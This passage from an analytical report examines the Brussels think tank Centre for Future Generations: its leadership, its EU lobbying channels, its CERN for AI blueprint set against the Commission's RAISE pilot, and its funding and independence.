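| Neurotechnology | Virginia Mahieu | Virginia Mahieu |
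| Climate interventions | Matthias Honegger | Nobody listed |
| Staff and workplace | Anneleen Willems | Nobody listed |
| Finance | Nobody listed | Britte De Herdt |

Only Reddel's departure has a public explanation. Petrova, Honegger or Willems could have moved to a role that CFG does not show on that page, so their missing names do not prove that they left. Still, two of the four technology programmes no longer had the director they had in December, and nobody on the page had Petrova's job of making the programmes work towards common goals.

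The gap in climate interventions is more surprising because CFG was expanding that work in 2026, with a six-month fellowship for young people on how to govern solar radiation modification and a grant from Giving Green, which recommends climate charities to donors. De Herdt's arrival added someone responsible for finance to the leadership page, a role missing from both December lists. She manages the daily finances and works on long-term strategy.

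## How does it present itself to EU institutions?

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) tells EU officials that it works as "a back office to policymakers". A back office is the part of a business where staff, unseen by customers, prepare papers for others to use in public. CFG's annual report places the phrase above its three stages of work: anticipate, inform and influence.

The word "influence" doesn't fit the image of a back office, which works on its employer's priorities, because CFG brings its own. In its 2023 plan, the International Center for Future Generations wrote that its activities "must always aim for a real-world, observable change in policies", such as a new or amended law. In its 2026–2028 plan, the Centre for Future Generations calls itself "solution agnostic", but on the next page it commits its AI programme to one solution, a CERN for AI. It is not improper to bring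 officials a finished proposal, and many are glad to have one, but officials who take CFG's advice are taking it from an advocate.

### Why EU law

CFG writes in the same plan, "By influencing EU policy, we shape international governance." Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect. A company that wants European customers has to follow EU rules, and often finds it cheaper to make one product to the strictest standard than several versions. Other governments may then copy the rules. In its submission on fairness between generations, CFG cites the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and the AI Act as examples of European standard-setting.

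The effect depends on access to the European market, so it is stronger for some of CFG's subjects than for others. It is stronger for brain-sensing headbands, because their makers want to sell them in Europe. It is weaker for spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, because a government that decided to do this would not need European customers, so the EU would have to fall back on diplomacy.

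CFG sees a similar limit in AI. *Building CERN for AI* says the EU finds it increasingly difficult to oversee industries based mostly outside its borders, and gives this as one reason for Europe to build advanced AI as well as regulate it.

### Consultations, briefings and a conference

CFG used several channels to engage with the European Biotech Act, a law to strengthen the EU's biotechnology industry. In spring 2025 it held a workshop on biosecurity and competitiveness. In September it hosted an evening on synthetic biology with speakers from the OECD and industry. It also met the cabinet (a small team of personal political advisers) of Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for the economy. In November it responded to the Commission's public consultation on the Act.

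Anyone can file a consultation response to put a position on the public record. A cabinet meeting is harder to get, and it gives access to people who advise a commissioner before the Commission agrees on a draft. The choice of cabinet also suited CFG's argument that the Act should treat biotechnology as "a strategic pillar, not a health file alone".

CFG says its advocacy helped turn biosecurity from a peripheral concern into a recognised priority in the Act. It cites no draft, amendment or official's account as evidence.

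CFG's climate team has relied more on private briefings. CFG lists meetings about solar radiation modification with officials from the Commission, Italy, France, Finland, Denmark, Belgium, the Netherlands and the UK. Of these countries, all but the UK have a vote in the Council. CFG also holds some events behind closed doors. At one, which it describes in its *AI industrial policy lunch discussion*, invited guests from government, industry, academia and civil society discussed what a CERN for AI should build, who should govern it and who should share the benefits.

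CFG belongs to a civil society forum on preparing for health emergencies and a coalition on responsible innovation under the EU's fairness strategy. Membership gives it regular contact with officials, though both groups have only an advisory role.

CFG's largest public event is the annual Think & Do conference. More than 250 people attended in October 2025, and the speakers included Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect". CFG counts 1,290 "registered guests" for its events in the annual report, but the policy plan it approved in November 2025 puts the number "hosted" at more than 650. The figures may differ because the plan was approved before the year ended and because not everyone who registers attends.

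### The Transparency Register

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is on the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of organisations that try to influence EU decisions. Its registration number is 286697251151-49, according to its *Financial information*. Kergueno (2026) reported in *Who really has the EU's ear?*, written for the campaign group Transparency International EU, that the register had more than 17,000 entries in spring 2026.

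The register is a poor guide to what a think tank spends on lobbying. Companies and trade associations declare a lobbying budget, while non-commercial bodies declare their whole operating budget, according to Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists*, a database built on the register. LobbyFacts' *European Youth Forum (YFJ)*, from a similar database, adds that NGOs and think tanks no longer have to give any figure for EU lobbying costs. CFG's €7 million budget is therefore not comparable to a technology company's lobbying budget.

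Register data can still show how many lobbyists an organisation declares and how often it meets the Commission. For example, LobbyFacts lists the equivalent of 27.5 full-time lobbyists and 47 Commission meetings for the European Youth Forum. CFG gives neither number in its annual report. It does report a 951% rise in website traffic, but that is a much weaker sign of access to policymakers.

### The plan for a CERN for AI

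CFG's best-known proposal is for European countries to share the cost of advanced AI. It is named after CERN, the laboratory near Geneva where European countries share the cost of particle physics machines that none could afford alone.

It published its first report in September 2024, when it was still ICFG. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues argued that Europe lacked scale. The EU's eight public supercomputers had about 32,000 specialised AI chips in total, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. They also argued that nobody knew how to make the most advanced AI reliable, and that Europe should not leave this scientific problem to foreign companies or hope to solve it by regulation alone.

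The second report, *Building CERN for AI*, published in January 2025, presents CFG researchers' design for the institution. It would study how AI systems work and why they fail, turn promising methods into large models, develop applications for public problems and improve the underlying hardware.

Research would run on two tracks. The first copies ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would have wide freedom to bring together teams from universities and companies for ambitious projects. The second track would employ researchers in-house, because sensitive work needs tighter security and people who can exchange ideas every day. Having two tracks is meant to get around the conflict between ARPA's practice of not hiring full-time researchers, which lets it change direction quickly, and the need for a laboratory building frontier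 models to keep its best people together.

Member countries would have the final say through a board of their representatives. Two expert boards would check whether the work still served the mission and whether systems were ready to be scaled up and released. The first members would be EU and European Economic Area countries and trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada.

CFG recommended setting it up as a Joint Undertaking, a partnership body under EU law like the one that runs the public supercomputers. CFG estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. Most of that would come from the EU, member countries and selected private partners, with some income from licensing technology and renting out computing power.

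### Did CFG put it on the agenda?

CFG says in its policy plan that it "helped get" the idea onto the EU's agenda in 2025. In its annual report, it says the January 2025 blueprint helped move the idea to the top of that agenda.

The dates count against the first claim. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, proposed a European AI Research Council modelled on CERN in July 2024. ICFG's first report came out on 4 September. The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU's 'last chance'* (2024), published the same day, reported that the idea was already "gaining traction" and had reached the high ranks of the Commission. CFG acknowledges this order in its annual report, describing the blueprint as its second report on an idea von der Leyen had floated.

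Others had called for a CERN for AI before CFG did. Hoos and Irgens, both directors of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, wrote in *The European Commission is playing with words* that AI scientists had been asking for one for nearly ten years. Another Brussels think tank, CEPS, published *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* in July 2024, and Juijn and colleagues link to it in their report. CFG's Reddel and Pataki mentioned previous proposals in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* but said these had focused narrowly on AI in science and academia.

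CFG has a better case for the second claim. Reddel and Pataki had described the CERN for AI as "a concept in search of detailed recommendations", and four months later CFG supplied a design with boards, a legal basis and a membership policy. In February 2025 von der Leyen raised the idea again at a summit in Paris, and the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore ran a full feature on CFG's research into the cost. The feature shows that a journalist found CFG's work useful, but not that the Commission changed its plans because of it.

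The Commission's plan turned out to be RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. In the European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), officials credit the Commission's own Scientific Advice Mechanism and cite the reports by Mario Draghi, Enrico Letta and Manuel Heitor. They do not mention CFG. Officials often use ideas without crediting them, so it is more useful to compare the designs:

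| | CFG's blueprint | RAISE pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Central research hub, plus outside programmes | "Virtual institute" linking existing laboratories |
| Legal basis | Joint Undertaking | EU research programmes, with a grant-funded secretariat |
| Main purpose | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | Basic AI research, and the use of AI in all sciences |
| Money | €30–35 billion over three years | €108 million, plus up to €600 million for access to computing, from the 2026–27 programme |

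Even with all the computing money included, the pilot has about 2% of the budget CFG proposed, though for two years instead of three.

CFG had tried to change this design. In its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, it asked the Commission to make RAISE independent, give it a physical hub and let it host the research arm of a CERN for AI. The Commission did not adopt the proposals for independence or a hub. CFG also suggested that RAISE use the public share of computing power in the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres. The Commission did promise scientists dedicated access to the gigafactories, but CFG was probably one of several respondents to raise the issue, since the Commission reported that its consultations had confirmed the growing importance of public computing in general.

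The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has described the Commission's RAISE initiative in two incompatible ways. In a press release, it warned that without focus the initiative "could end up being everything and nothing at once". In its fairness submission to the Commission, it wrote that its proposal was "now being developed by the Commission as the RAISE initiative". The press release is closer to the facts. Hoos and Irgens write more bluntly that the Commission has not established "anything resembling a CERN for AI".

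RAISE has grown since, but in June 2026 it was still a virtual institute in its pilot phase rather than a laboratory, and it was looking for scientists to join its advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). In October the Commission announced pledges of support from companies and foundations including Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). The Commission wants to expand RAISE under the research programme that starts in 2028, according to Science Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. CFG's design could still be relevant to that expansion.

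CFG makes a smaller claim about its AI scenarios, that the Commission's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report "referenced" some of the thinking in them about AI's effects on work. CFG gives no page or quotation, so this remains its own account. A reference would show that someone in the Commission had read the scenarios and thought them worth mentioning, but not that they had influenced any decision.

### How independent is it?

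CFG has loosened its rules on donors. In 2023, ICFG wrote that to maintain its independence it would "not accept corporate donations or apply for government grants". CFG now rules out only "primary funding" from governments or corporations, according to its funding page. CFG does not define "primary" there. If the word means more than half of CFG's income, a company could provide up to half without breaking the rule. CFG still refuses money from political parties and from groups that exist to further party interests.

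Within two years, the change allowed CFG to take funding that the old rule would have excluded. In June 2025 its climate team began SAFEGEOGOV, a project with the University of Leeds and the OECD on how governments might handle solar radiation modification in the 2030s. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body, pays for it.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) calls itself "entirely philanthropically funded" in a profile that also mentions its 2025 think-tank listing. That description is out of date if ARIA, a British government agency, funds one of its projects. CFG discloses the ARIA money in its annual report, but anyone who read only the profile would think all its funding was philanthropic.

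A public research grant creates connections that readers should know about, even if it doesn't bias the results. For example, CFG's response on AI in science recommended the ARPA model and named ARIA as a European adaptation of it. The mention is brief, and there is no sign that money prompted it.

Dreamery, the founder's foundation, provided much of CFG's seed funding. CFG states on its funding page that Dreamery has also backed "pro-climate and pro-European" parties in the Netherlands, Germany and at the European level, as well as youth-led campaign groups. CFG does not take money from parties, and taking it from Dreamery does not break its rule, since Dreamery also funds much else. The connection could still make a politician from a rival party wary, but CFG deserves credit for disclosing it.

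CFG says it will work with politicians across the spectrum, except those whose positions encourage misogyny, discrimination, violations of human rights or other extreme behaviour. Some evidence suggests it reaches beyond the parties Dreamery might favour. The people quoted in its annual report include Eva Maydell, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, and Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, another centre-right member.

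CFG's other safeguards are publishing a list of its funders and broadening its income. It would "ultimately like" no single donor to provide a majority of its annual income, but expects this to take time. The wording suggests that one donor still provided more than half in 2025, which would have been over €2.7 million. Dreamery promised €2 million a year in 2023, so either a donor was giving more than that or CFG was being cautious about future years. CFG's funding page lists donors without amounts, so it does not show which explanation is correct.

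### What outsiders think of it

The most enthusiastic comments about CFG are in its own annual report. Zenner says that "no one else is using foresight for digital policymaking", which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own foresight reports. Peter Frølich, a Norwegian member of parliament, says he had never learned so much about a new topic in one meeting. Pascal Maigne of the French health ministry calls a CFG document useful because it is the first to bring together all the global initiatives for governing neurotechnology. CFG chose these comments and had no reason to include complaints, so they show that some policymakers valued its help but not how typical those policymakers were.

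On Think Tanks, a group that studies the sector, named CFG one of its "100 Think Tanks to Watch" in 2025, based on peer nominations. In his introduction to the annual report, Thomas Lingard calls the list the "Top 100 Think Tanks to watch", which makes it sound like a ranking.

There is less independent comment, and most of it is about the CERN for AI. SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness* summarises the first report without taking a side. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, thanks CFG for working out "in practical, mechanistic detail" how the institution could function. He was defending it against Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, whose objection he describes as being about academic credentials. Credentials are a weak reason to reject a design that others can read and check, though a plan to spend €30 billion on research needs support from researchers.

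Hoos and Irgens do not discuss CFG, but their account of why CERN succeeded implies a more serious objection to its blueprint. Like CFG, they want Europe to bring talent and equipment together in one place and fund it properly. But they want an international treaty, because it would protect funding for decades. They also want only public money, to keep private interests out of decisions. CFG chose a Joint Undertaking, which the EU can create under its existing treaties. It would accept private partners to help research reach the market, but leave ultimate control with the member countries as a safeguard.
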